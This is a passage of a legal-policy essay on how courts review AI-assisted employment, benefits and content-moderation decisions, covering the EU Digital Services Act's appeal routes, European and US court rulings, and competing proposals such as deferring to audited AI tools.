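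Courts could divide AI-assisted employment decisions along the same line, letting the employer judge who is the better salesperson, with or without software, and deciding for themselves whether race or age affected the choice. The Court's conditions for giving weight to an award also suit AI tools quite well. A bias test of the same tool, for the same kind of job, would deserve some weight, but a supplier's general assurance that its product is fair would deserve almost none.

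The two questions often depend on the same facts. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a 58-year-old woman because software ranked her the least productive. If the judge accepts the ranking as a business matter, the employer has a lawful reason and her age claim is nearly lost. But the ranking may be wrong because the software counts parcels and ignores their weight, and managers give the heavy ones to older staff. Her judge should be free to examine the basis for the ranking whenever the employer relies on it to answer a discrimination claim, just as Alexander's judge was free to look again at the defective parts.

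This kind of split does not help a worker whose score is wrong for an innocent reason, such as software confusing her with a colleague of the same name. A private employer in the US would probably not break the law by dismissing her. A British tribunal would ask whether a reasonable employer would have checked the score, and a driver in the EU could demand an explanation and a review.

Employers can also avoid the split by contract. In *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced an individual's agreement to arbitrate an age discrimination claim. In *14 Penn Plaza v. Pyett* (2009), it allowed a union to agree to arbitrate such claims for its members if the contract says so clearly. Under these clauses, the arbitrator decides the discrimination claim too, and a court reviews that decision as narrowly as any other award.

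## Content moderation

Large online platforms decide far more cases than any employer or benefits office. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online services, all but the smallest platforms must file an explanation in a public database each time they remove or restrict something a user posted. On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed about 3.8 billion explanations filed by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or roughly 21 million a day.

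Most of the moderation decisions that platforms report to the EU's DSA Transparency Database have little to do with speech. A few marketplaces dominate the total, according to Kieran Maynard's *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, and Google Shopping alone withdraws hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Platforms reported that 43% of the decisions were fully automated, and software may have found the content in many of the others before a person made the decision. The figures depend on how carefully each company fills in the form, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites several studies that found large differences between platforms.

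Platforms also write most of the rules they apply. In the first half of 2025, 99% of their moderation decisions enforced their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A court that reviews the deletion of a post therefore usually has to interpret a company's terms, rather than a statute as in a benefits case.

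Both sides make free speech arguments, with users wanting to publish their posts and platforms claiming a right to choose what they carry. The people a post attacks also have an interest, but they are seldom in court.

### A removed photograph

In December 2025 a photographer from Czechia disputed Facebook's removal of a nude picture. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules required. The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives someone in this position a right to reasons and three places to complain.

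#### The statement of reasons

Under Article 17, the platform must tell the user:

- what it has restricted, and where relevant for how long and in which countries;
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on somebody's report;
- whether software found the post or helped to take the decision;
- which law or rule the post breaks, and why;
- how to complain to the platform, to an outside body or to a court.

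A notice that says only "adult nudity" would not be enough for the photographer, who needs to know whether Facebook missed the blurring or thought it inadequate. Many notices seem to explain too little. According to heise online's *DSA Report*, Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible DSA breaches in 2025, and people mainly objected to poor reasons for account suspensions and unclear removals.

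#### The internal complaint

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the process. The article does not specify how much a person must do, so a court could have to decide whether the human review was only symbolic, as Dutch judges found Uber's was.

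The European Commission counts 165 million internal appeals since the rules began. Platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of them, or almost 50 million cases. As with refusals of health coverage, the reversal rate on appeal is not an error rate for all decisions, but the complaint stage clearly corrects many of them.

An appeal is of limited use if users cannot explain why they think the decision was wrong. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users challenge its decisions effectively, partly because users apparently could not add explanations or evidence to an appeal (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

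#### The out-of-court bodies

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there are now eleven such bodies, all free to users. The platform pays the costs whether it wins or loses. It must engage with the body in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision, because lawmakers feared that binding decisions would privatise the courts.

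The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its staff look at the content and decide for themselves whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. This is close to de novo review, except that the staff apply the company's rules. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

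In the year to March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes and decided 10,285. In 7,378 of those the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Those defaults don't show whether the platform was right. In the other 2,907 cases the Centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. With the defaults included, the figure would be 88%.

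| What the user disputed | Decisions on the merits | Share in the user's favour | Defaults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | 1,200 |
| The platform left up a post that someone had reported | Over 2,100 | 63% | 1,100 |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | 5,000 |

User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, has a similar problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at User Rights, reports that the body found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings in 2025, and in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have handed over, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and it decided nearly all of those for the user. The Commission's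 figure of 52% for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 does not separate defaults from other decisions.

Even the rates on the merits come from a selected group of cases. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech and similar harms brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed a post that a platform had left up. They chose posts they thought broke the rules.

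Users who win a dispute often see no change on the platform. Eder and colleagues found that TikTok handled the content in line with User Rights' decisions in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of its decisions on the three organisations' disputes that platforms carried out after receiving them. Users with suspended accounts do worst. They brought more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100.

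Sullivan and colleagues, who write from an industry partnership of platforms, blame part of the trouble on the lack of fees. The Commission's original proposal followed a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which users paid a fee for an outside appeal, got it back if they won, and the outcome bound the platform. The appeals made the platform's decisions more accurate. The final law made the fee optional, and bodies that compete for users have dropped it, so nothing discourages weak complaints.

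The platforms pay for the present system, so their partnership has an interest in the argument. User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible, but about half of those rejections concerned disputes that Article 21 does not cover, and a small fee would do little to deter people who misunderstand the rules. An outside study that the European Commission published on 13 November 2026, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, lists fees as one of five problem areas, along with eligibility, the exchange of case information, notice to users and the implementation of decisions.

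#### The courts

Users can go to court at any stage, whether or not they have complained elsewhere. Few will, because a lawyer costs far more than most posts are worth. The best-known Dutch claimant sued under the EU's small claims procedure, which allows people to sue a company in another member state for up to €5,000 without a lawyer.

### Germany: notice and a chance to respond

In August 2018 Facebook deleted two German users' posts for hate speech and temporarily blocked their accounts. One user had complained that migrants could murder and rape without consequences, and the other had written that migrants could only murder and steal. Both sued, and in July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to restore the posts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021).

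The judges accepted that Facebook may ban speech that the criminal law allows. They weighed users' freedom of expression against the company's freedom to run its business, and held the terms invalid because they did not promise users basic procedural protections. Facebook had to commit to telling users about a removal, at least afterwards, and about an account block beforehand. In both cases it also had to commit to giving the reason, letting the user respond, and then making a new decision.

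The users got their posts back regardless of whether the posts were hate speech. By contrast, a claimant who wins on procedure against a benefits office usually gets a new decision. Facebook could still ban similar posts under properly written terms.

The court relied on the ordinary German law of standard contracts. Etteldorf (2021), in *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective*, notes that the court used the vague wording of contract law to take fundamental rights into account, without holding that the constitution directly binds a private company. Facebook's lawyer called the requirement of a hearing before a block "completely impractical". The DSA later required providers to give reasons by the time a restriction takes effect, but it does not generally require a hearing first.

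### Amsterdam: a hidden restriction

Users can challenge a moderation decision only if they know about it. Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, paid for a premium account on X. In October 2023 he shared a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse images. X's software for detecting such images then restricted his whole account. His posts no longer appeared in search results or in the feeds of people who did not follow him. X did not tell him about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users. Three months later X acknowledged that the post had not broken its rules.

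X argued that its terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) held that X could not rely on this clause because it was unfair under EU consumer law, and decided afresh whether X had kept its side of the contract. Preventing the spread of child abuse images would have justified the restriction, but Mekić had not posted any. The court awarded him $1.87, the price of the service he had missed. American courts, by contrast, treat similar wording in a health plan as a reason to defer to the insurer.

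The judge also found that none of X's messages to Mekić met the requirements of Article 17. X said that it could not be expected to explain every restriction, given the number of posts on its platform. The judge replied that large platforms have greater duties under the DSA. But the court refused to formally declare the breach, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him. A platform can therefore withhold its explanation until somebody sues, with little consequence. The strongest order, which concerned a different article of the DSA, gave X two weeks to provide a proper contact point, with a penalty of €100 a day up to €100,000.

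Mekić had more success under data protection law. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that, in a separate ruling a day earlier, the same court ordered X to explain the automated decision and to disclose his "reputation scores" and his entries in Guano, an internal system that records moderation actions on an account. X gave him the entries but redacted large parts as trade secrets.

On appeal, the judges of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full entries themselves and reviewed the redactions group by group. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which could help people who run bots. It rejected most of the other redactions because X could not say what concrete harm disclosure would do. The April 2026 ruling left X facing a fine of €4,000 a day, according to MLex's *X must grant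 user access to his own data* (2026).

Similar rights might extend to how platforms rank posts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that showing someone particular content through a recommender system could count as an automated decision under the GDPR if the consequences are serious.

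### The United States: little to review

An American user would probably have lost each of these cases. The First Amendment protects people from censorship by the government, not by private companies such as platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and judges have applied it to decisions to remove posts as well as to leave them up.

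In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a writer sued after Twitter banned her under its rule against misgendering transgender people. A California appeal court held that Section 230 barred her claims. It also pointed to terms that let Twitter close an account for any reason or none. An Amsterdam court rejected a similar clause in the company's terms in 2024. Some contract claims survive Section 230. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let users sue over an alleged promise to act against fraudulent advertisements, though a company can avoid such claims by promising little.

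The U.S. Supreme Court added a constitutional obstacle in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. According to the opinion's opening, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-First Amendment-Speech-Internet-Social Media*, the laws also required platforms to give users an individual explanation when removing their posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, but the majority made clear that moderation can itself be protected speech.

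Lawyers disagree about how far that protection goes. Goldman (2024) reads the opinion as a strong endorsement of platforms' rights, while *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) argues that the opinion clearly protects only the enforcement of a platform's own content rules. Even on McBrien's reading, it would protect the removal of the Czech photograph, so a judge who ordered Facebook to restore the picture would be interfering with Meta's speech. Congress might also be unable to copy Article 17, because the Court told the lower courts to consider whether the duty to explain burdens platforms' expression too much.

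### The Oversight Board

Outside the EU, a Facebook or Instagram user's best chance of an independent review is the Oversight Board, which Meta created in 2020 and funds through a trust. The Board reviews, without deferring to Meta, whether the company's decision was consistent with its content policies, stated values and responsibilities under international human rights standards. The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law, but Meta may reject the Board's wider recommendations.

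The Board chooses its own cases. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions. It has since added short summary decisions for cases in which Meta admits a mistake, but it still decides only a tiny fraction of appeals. It often overturns Meta, but this is weak evidence about moderation in general because the Board looks for difficult and important cases. Its main influence is on Meta's rules.

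### Reviewing the system instead of the post

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argued in 2022 that regulators pay too much attention to individual posts. The most important choices come earlier, when a company decides how confident its software must be before it removes a post, or how many moderators to hire for each language. If a platform lowers that confidence threshold from 95% to 80%, it will catch more hate speech but also delete more innocent posts. An appeal about one post cannot settle whether that tradeoff is a good one. Correcting many individual decisions may even make a badly designed system look accountable.

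The DSA already provides for some review of this kind. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their systems each year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. These audits can find failures that no single user could discover. KPMG, the consultancy, found that 43% of audit reports for 2024–25 gave a negative opinion on whether platforms promptly told people who had reported content about the decision and how to contest it.

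Courts can also review the design of a system. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram made it hard to find and keep a feed that does not rely on profiling. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) calls the decision the first of its kind. The judges did not have to examine any post, and Meta changed the design for all its Dutch users. An appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2026, Reuters reported, though Meta said it would contest the case in full proceedings.

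The objection is that none of this helps the person whose post was removed or whose account was suspended. A video maker who loses her income when a platform suspends her account is not helped by an audit that finds 97% of suspensions correct. Hers may be among the other 3%, and she has a right to be heard whatever the overall accuracy rate. Delay also matters, since restoring a post about an election a month after the vote does little good.

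Individual disputes can also provide evidence that audits may miss. digiQ, a Slovak association, sent Appeals Centre Europe posts that attacked Roma, migrants and other groups. Most were hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or never assessed. The Centre found that 84% of the posts it reviewed broke the platforms' rules, and it passed these cases to the European Commission and national regulators for their report on systemic risks. Because digiQ chose the posts, this figure does not measure how much Slovak hate speech the filters miss, but it gives auditors a reason to test the filters in Slovak.

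Review of the system could restore an individual remedy for the users whose accounts were suspended. Most of them received a default decision that changed nothing, because the reviewers never saw the post that led to the suspension, which platforms sometimes say they cannot find. A regulator could require platforms to keep that post and hand it over on request, and thousands of people would then get a decision on the merits. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Commission asked for public comments as part of its evaluation of the DSA, which covers both internal complaints and the out-of-court bodies.

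## Choosing the standard: the main proposals compared

Courts have so far reviewed AI-assisted decisions under existing standards, and lawyers disagree about whether they should continue to do so. Mallett's *Judicial Deference to Agency Action Based on AI* (2023) took up the question when American courts still deferred to agencies' readings of statutes. *Loper Bright* ended that deference the next year, so the American debate now mostly concerns facts, predictions and policy choices. The main proposals are that courts keep the existing standard, review some decisions more closely, decide afresh when no person exercised judgment, defer to agencies that audit their AI, or defer only to tools with a proven record at a specific task.

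### Keep the existing standard

On this view AI is a tool, and the official who uses it is responsible for the result. Coglianese thinks the existing American test is strict enough, and Samiul Huq thinks the same of the English one. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, explain how much the American test already demands. Courts have long required agencies to explain the assumptions behind their mathematical models and defend them when challenged. An agency that relies on a language model would therefore have to explain how it chose the model, what it asked, how it checked the answers and why it trusts them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has also warned that an agency may fail to consider public comments properly if it depends on "severely skewed" staff summaries, and the same warning could apply to AI summaries.

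Keeping the existing standard also means courts don't have to define AI. Canadian judges could review visa refusals that involved Chinook, a spreadsheet tool, without deciding whether it counts as AI.

The main difficulty is that the existing tests rely on written reasons. *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* (2023) raised the concern that judges could not examine an AI adjudicator's reasoning as they examine a human one's. The concern now is almost the reverse, that AI can write reasons that look sound when judges examine them. *Vavilov and Generative AI*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, describes experiments in which language models, given the parties' arguments and the relevant law, wrote persuasive reasons with a sound legal basis. Judges can therefore no longer safely take a careful decision letter as a sign that somebody thought carefully.

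Plausible written reasons can also conceal a flawed tool. The Regulatory Review describes how Amazon built a model to identify promising job applicants and found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The team tried to correct the bias, then abandoned the project because it could not rule out other biases. A manager using that model could have written a sensible reason for every rejection. Judges applying the existing standard can detect such a problem only if they look beyond the written reasons and ask for the prompts, outputs and test results.

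### Review some decisions more closely

Paul Craig's suggestion of more searching review where AI endangers fundamental rights has an American counterpart. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, want judges to weigh three factors:

- how far Congress left the agency to make value judgments;
- what the AI did, and at what stage;
- whether the decision affects rights or safety.

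Orbea and Froude give the example of a policy on where to house pregnant teenagers who enter the United States without their parents. Officials have to choose between stricter and freer shelters and decide what reproductive health care to offer. Orbea and Froude doubt that AI should balance such priorities, and they want courts to look hard at any policy in which it does.

*Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026) gives closer review a basis in constitutional theory. One traditional justification for judicial review in the United States is that it protects minorities from discrimination by the legislature, and Katyal argues that AI decision-making poses a similar challenge. A group harmed by a model may be too small to change the policy through elections, and its members may not know they share a complaint.

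The factor about the AI's role is the hardest to apply. Orbea and Froude are fairly relaxed about experts using AI to summarise documents, since the experts can check the result. But if a summary of a medical file leaves out one of the letters in it, that omission can settle a disability claim. The agency also holds most of the evidence about how heavily it relied on a system, and it would have a reason to understate its reliance if heavy reliance led to closer review. The factor about rights is much easier to apply, because a court knows from the start whether a case concerns someone's liberty, home or basic income.

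Huq would object that closer review is unnecessary, because the English standard already asks more of officials who rely heavily on AI.

### Decide afresh when nobody exercised judgment

Judges defer to somebody's judgment, so if nobody exercised judgment, they have nothing to defer to. A US appeals court reasoned this way in *Nichols v. Prudential*, where an insurer had failed to decide a claim in time.

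Australian Public Law's *Reason Giving without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google service to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. If a draft misstates what a witness said and the official approves it, a court that must accept the official's findings of fact may be unable to correct the mistake, even though no person ever made that finding. Fresh review would allow the court to correct it.

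Frazier's *AI Deference* proposes a related rule for questions of law, under which courts would give no persuasive weight to an agency's reading of a statute or regulation if AI generated or substantially shaped it. Frazier argues that AI makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, lacks informed judgment and interprets the same text inconsistently. Since *Loper Bright*, American judges decide for themselves what statutes mean, so for statutes the rule would remove only the respect judges give to an agency's persuasive reading.

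If fresh review depends on whether a human was present, an agency could easily avoid it by telling officials to add a sentence of their own to each file. In a post on Notice & Comment, Bridget Dooling calls the "human in the loop" an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public. Proving that the human did nothing can also be expensive. The plaintiffs in the humanities grants case needed thousands of documents and sworn testimony.

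Fresh review also moves the decision to a judge, who may know less than the agency and whom the legislature did not choose to make it. This objection is serious for policy questions, such as where to set an air quality limit, but weak for factual ones, such as whether a man earned A$1,000 in a particular fortnight. Courts could decide the factual questions themselves and send the policy questions back to the agency for a person to consider.

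Courts may lack the time for closer review. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

### Deference to audit

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that courts stop deferring to an agency's expertise and defer to its testing instead. Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it a mistake to ask agencies to explain each AI output, because the explanation may be invented afterwards and shows only that the agency can tell a good story. His alternative works as follows:

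1. The agency compiles a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier records the system's purpose, its data, its error rates for different groups, the attempts to make it fail, the plan for monitoring it and every change to it. It also names the officials responsible. Systems with higher stakes need more detail.
2. Independent auditors confirm that the testing met set standards.
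3. The court then presumes that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. An agency that skipped the audit faces more sceptical review.
4. A challenger can still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

The dossier would belong to the administrative record, so a claimant would receive it without months of argument over documents.

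Caputo also wants a new procedure when a model changes materially. If an agency replaces its model and the share of disability claims it approves falls from 62% to 51%, the rules have changed for claimants even though the regulations are the same. Caputo would look at whether an update changes results, the factors that drive them, the effect on particular groups or the system's basic design. For a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain what it expects to happen. If the update in effect amends a rule, the usual procedure for amending rules would apply. Arkansas lost in court over its care formula for a similar reason.

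The best argument for the proposal is that an agency can reuse one evaluation across thousands of decisions and has a reason to look for faults before they hurt anyone. But an audit, like an office's error rates, cannot establish what happened in one claimant's file. Caputo's presumption should therefore cover only the tool's reliability, not what the official did with its output or whether the claimant had a chance to reply.

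#### Who audits the auditor

Courts can check that an agency produced the documents and followed the procedure, but Caputo accepts that they cannot check whether the documents are accurate or the procedure adequate. For that, he would rely on three layers of auditors. Each agency would have its own audit unit, which might share the blind spots of the staff it examines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the agencies' inspectors general would audit from outside. A central office, perhaps in the White House, would review the systems with the greatest effects.

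Most of these auditors work for the executive branch, which is also pressing agencies to adopt AI. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. Congress would therefore find it hard to create an independent audit agency within the executive branch. A White House office is poorly placed to fail a tool that the president wants agencies to use. The GAO answers to Congress and has already criticised Medicare's WISeR pilot, but it would need many more technical staff. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact.

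One partial solution is to let the challenger test the audit. Caputo suggests that courts could order a supplier to show confidential material to the challenger's experts, who would have to keep it secret. Those experts could run the system on cases the auditors had never seen. If they found twice as many errors as the auditors had, the judge would have good reason to drop the presumption.

#### Whether courts can judge an audit

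Caputo says a court cannot evaluate the parameters of a model of how pollution spreads through the air, but can evaluate how the agency validated it. He may underestimate judges, since in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* a court rejected that kind of model because it did not fit the chemical in question. Without knowing how a neural network works, judges can similarly ask whether an audit tested the version in use, whether the test cases resembled the claimant's, and how many of those cases involved people like her. They should also ask who decided what the right answers were, since a match with officials' past decisions proves little if the officials were wrong.

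An audit can also give a court more documents than it can use. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a system harder to understand. They add that many faults lie outside the model, for example in its purpose or its users' assumptions, and they want records of the whole process. Caputo's dossier covers the human reviewers, and he suggests tracking how fast they approve recommendations and how often they override them. Override rates alone prove little, however.

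### Defer only to validated tools

Coglianese would let an agency rely on an AI tool that it has shown to work for the task. He contrasts this with a review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. DOGE staff asked a language model to find contracts that did not directly support patient care, and treated the ones it picked, including contracts for critical safety equipment, as candidates for cancellation. The employee who wrote the code later admitted that it had made mistakes and said nobody should simply run it and follow the results.

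This proposal gives courts a manageable question, since judges can weigh an error rate for a repeated task as evidence. But the line should depend on the task, not the type of software. An agency can measure how well a general-purpose model sorts 10,000 public comments, but not how well it chooses an ozone limit.

A narrow tool can also pass its tests and still measure the wrong thing. The Regulatory Review describes how Arkansas's software reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". The entry was accurate, and a test of whether the software calculated correctly from its inputs would have found no error. Validation also becomes outdated when the supplier updates the model. Tests from March do not cover a model updated in June, so Coglianese's proposal needs something like Caputo's trigger to keep the validation current.

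### The arithmetic of appeals and audits

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of standard can achieve. Suppose an agency uses AI to make 10,000 decisions and wrongly decides 5% of them, or 500, against the person affected. If 2% of those people sue, 10 cases reach a court. Light review might correct 3 of those errors and fresh review 8. Even fresh review would then leave 492 people with a wrong decision.

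Suppose instead that the agency has independent experts re-examine 300 random files. They should find about 15 errors, which puts the error rate near 5%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The whole batch probably contains between 250 and 750 errors. If 9 of the 15 come from the same fault, such as a summary that leaves out surgeons' letters, that fault may account for roughly 300 errors overall. The agency could then fix the fault and reopen the affected files.

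| Approach (invented figures) | Files examined | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light review, 2% sue | 10 | 3 | 497 |
| Fresh review, 2% sue | 10 | 8 | 492 |
| Light review, 6% sue | 30 | 9 | 491 |
| Random audit, correcting only the errors found | 300 | About 15 | About 485 |
| Random audit, then repair of the common fault | 300, plus the reopened files | About 300 | About 200 |

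Moving from light to fresh review helps 5 people out of 500. Tripling the number who sue helps slightly more, even under light review. Clear notices and free help with appeals may therefore matter more than the standard. The share who sue may already be rising. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that British tribunals that hear administrative appeals have record backlogs, and that people's use of AI may partly explain them.

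The audit has limits too. If one ethnic group makes up a tenth of the claimants, only about 30 of the 300 files will be theirs. The experts would expect one or two errors in those files at the average error rate and three at double that rate, which is too small a difference to tell the rates apart reliably. To detect discrimination, they would have to deliberately sample more of that group's files.

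The figures also leave out deterrence, the value of a hearing, and the time each approach takes. A single ruling can deter an agency from repeating a mistake in the next 10,000 cases, so the benefit of those 10 lawsuits may be much larger than the table shows. An audit does not give anyone a hearing. If each file takes two hours, the audit needs 600 hours of expert time, which is a lot for a small office but probably less than the lawyers would spend on ten lawsuits. Some people whose decisions were right will also sue, and fresh review takes longer in their cases too.

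Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, acknowledged in a speech that judicial review is not the only way to regulate AI, or even the main one. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, would put more weight on rules that agencies set for their own algorithms. But an agency has less reason to follow its own rules if nobody outside can enforce them, for example through lawsuits.

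### Orders aimed at the whole system

An audit can find a fault that affects many people, but a court can act on it only if somebody brings the right case. A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone the fault affected. It works well for a missing notice or a secret formula, because the answer is the same for each member, but much less well for deciding how many hours of care each person needs. Members also have to show that the system handled their cases, which three of the six people suing Cigna over PxDx could not do.

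American plaintiffs now have more reason to sue as a class, because the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people other than the plaintiffs. The Court left open whether judges may still cancel an unlawful agency policy for everyone.

Annulling every decision can also do harm. Caputo points out that if an AI system has decided millions of claims, annulling them all could leave people unaffected by the fault without a settled decision. He would often send the matter back to the agency while leaving the decisions in force, but would allow annulment if the system had systematically refused eligible people. Courts could also order a specific repair or an outside audit. Such orders are slow to carry out when the agency has to build something new, as Idaho's budget case shows.

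The court in the humanities grants case had a simpler task, because it only had to undo what officials had done. It barred the government from enforcing the cancellations or spending the money on anything else, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). But the ruling came late for some people. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 book grant that required her to take a year's leave. The grant was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment.

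### Would any proposal have changed the results?

The humanities grants and the Quebec arbitration award are useful test cases because the challengers won both under existing law.

| Proposal | Humanities grants | Quebec award |
|---|---|---|
| Existing standard | Cancellations unlawful, as the court held | Award annulled, as the court held |
| Closer review | Same result | The award might have survived |
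| Fresh decision if nobody exercised judgment | Probably the same, with much more work for the judge | Same if the arbitrator's own part counted as judgment; otherwise Osman might have lost |
| Deference to audit | Same result | Same result |
| Deference only to validated tools | Same result | Same result |

In the grants case, McMahon did not defer to the government on the constitutional questions or on DOGE's authority, and she already applied strict scrutiny to the use of race. Closer review would therefore have added nothing. A rule requiring her to decide afresh could have made her assess more than 1,400 projects, when the plaintiffs only needed her to reverse the cancellations.

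Nobody had audited ChatGPT or tested it for this task, so the government could not have claimed deference on either ground. Even a perfect audit would not have helped the government, because if ChatGPT had correctly identified every project connected with DEI, officials would still have punished grantees for their views. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* observes that language models are bad at resisting misguided instructions. An audit that looks only at the tool would miss a fault in the instruction.

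The Quebec case is more surprising, because a stricter standard could have helped the side that lost. The Quebec Superior Court could not review the merits. If a stricter standard had allowed it to, the judge might have found the 90-day notice clause valid and upheld the award despite the invented sources.

It is less clear whether a rule of fresh decision would have applied. Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, quote the court as saying that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". If he exercised some judgment himself, the case does not meet the rule's condition that nobody did. An audit or validation of his legal research tool would have made no difference, since neither could show that he had checked these citations.

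If the court had decided the dispute itself, it would have taken away the arbitration the parties had agreed to. Osman could then have lost its claim in court, whereas the annulment gave it another chance before a new arbitrator.
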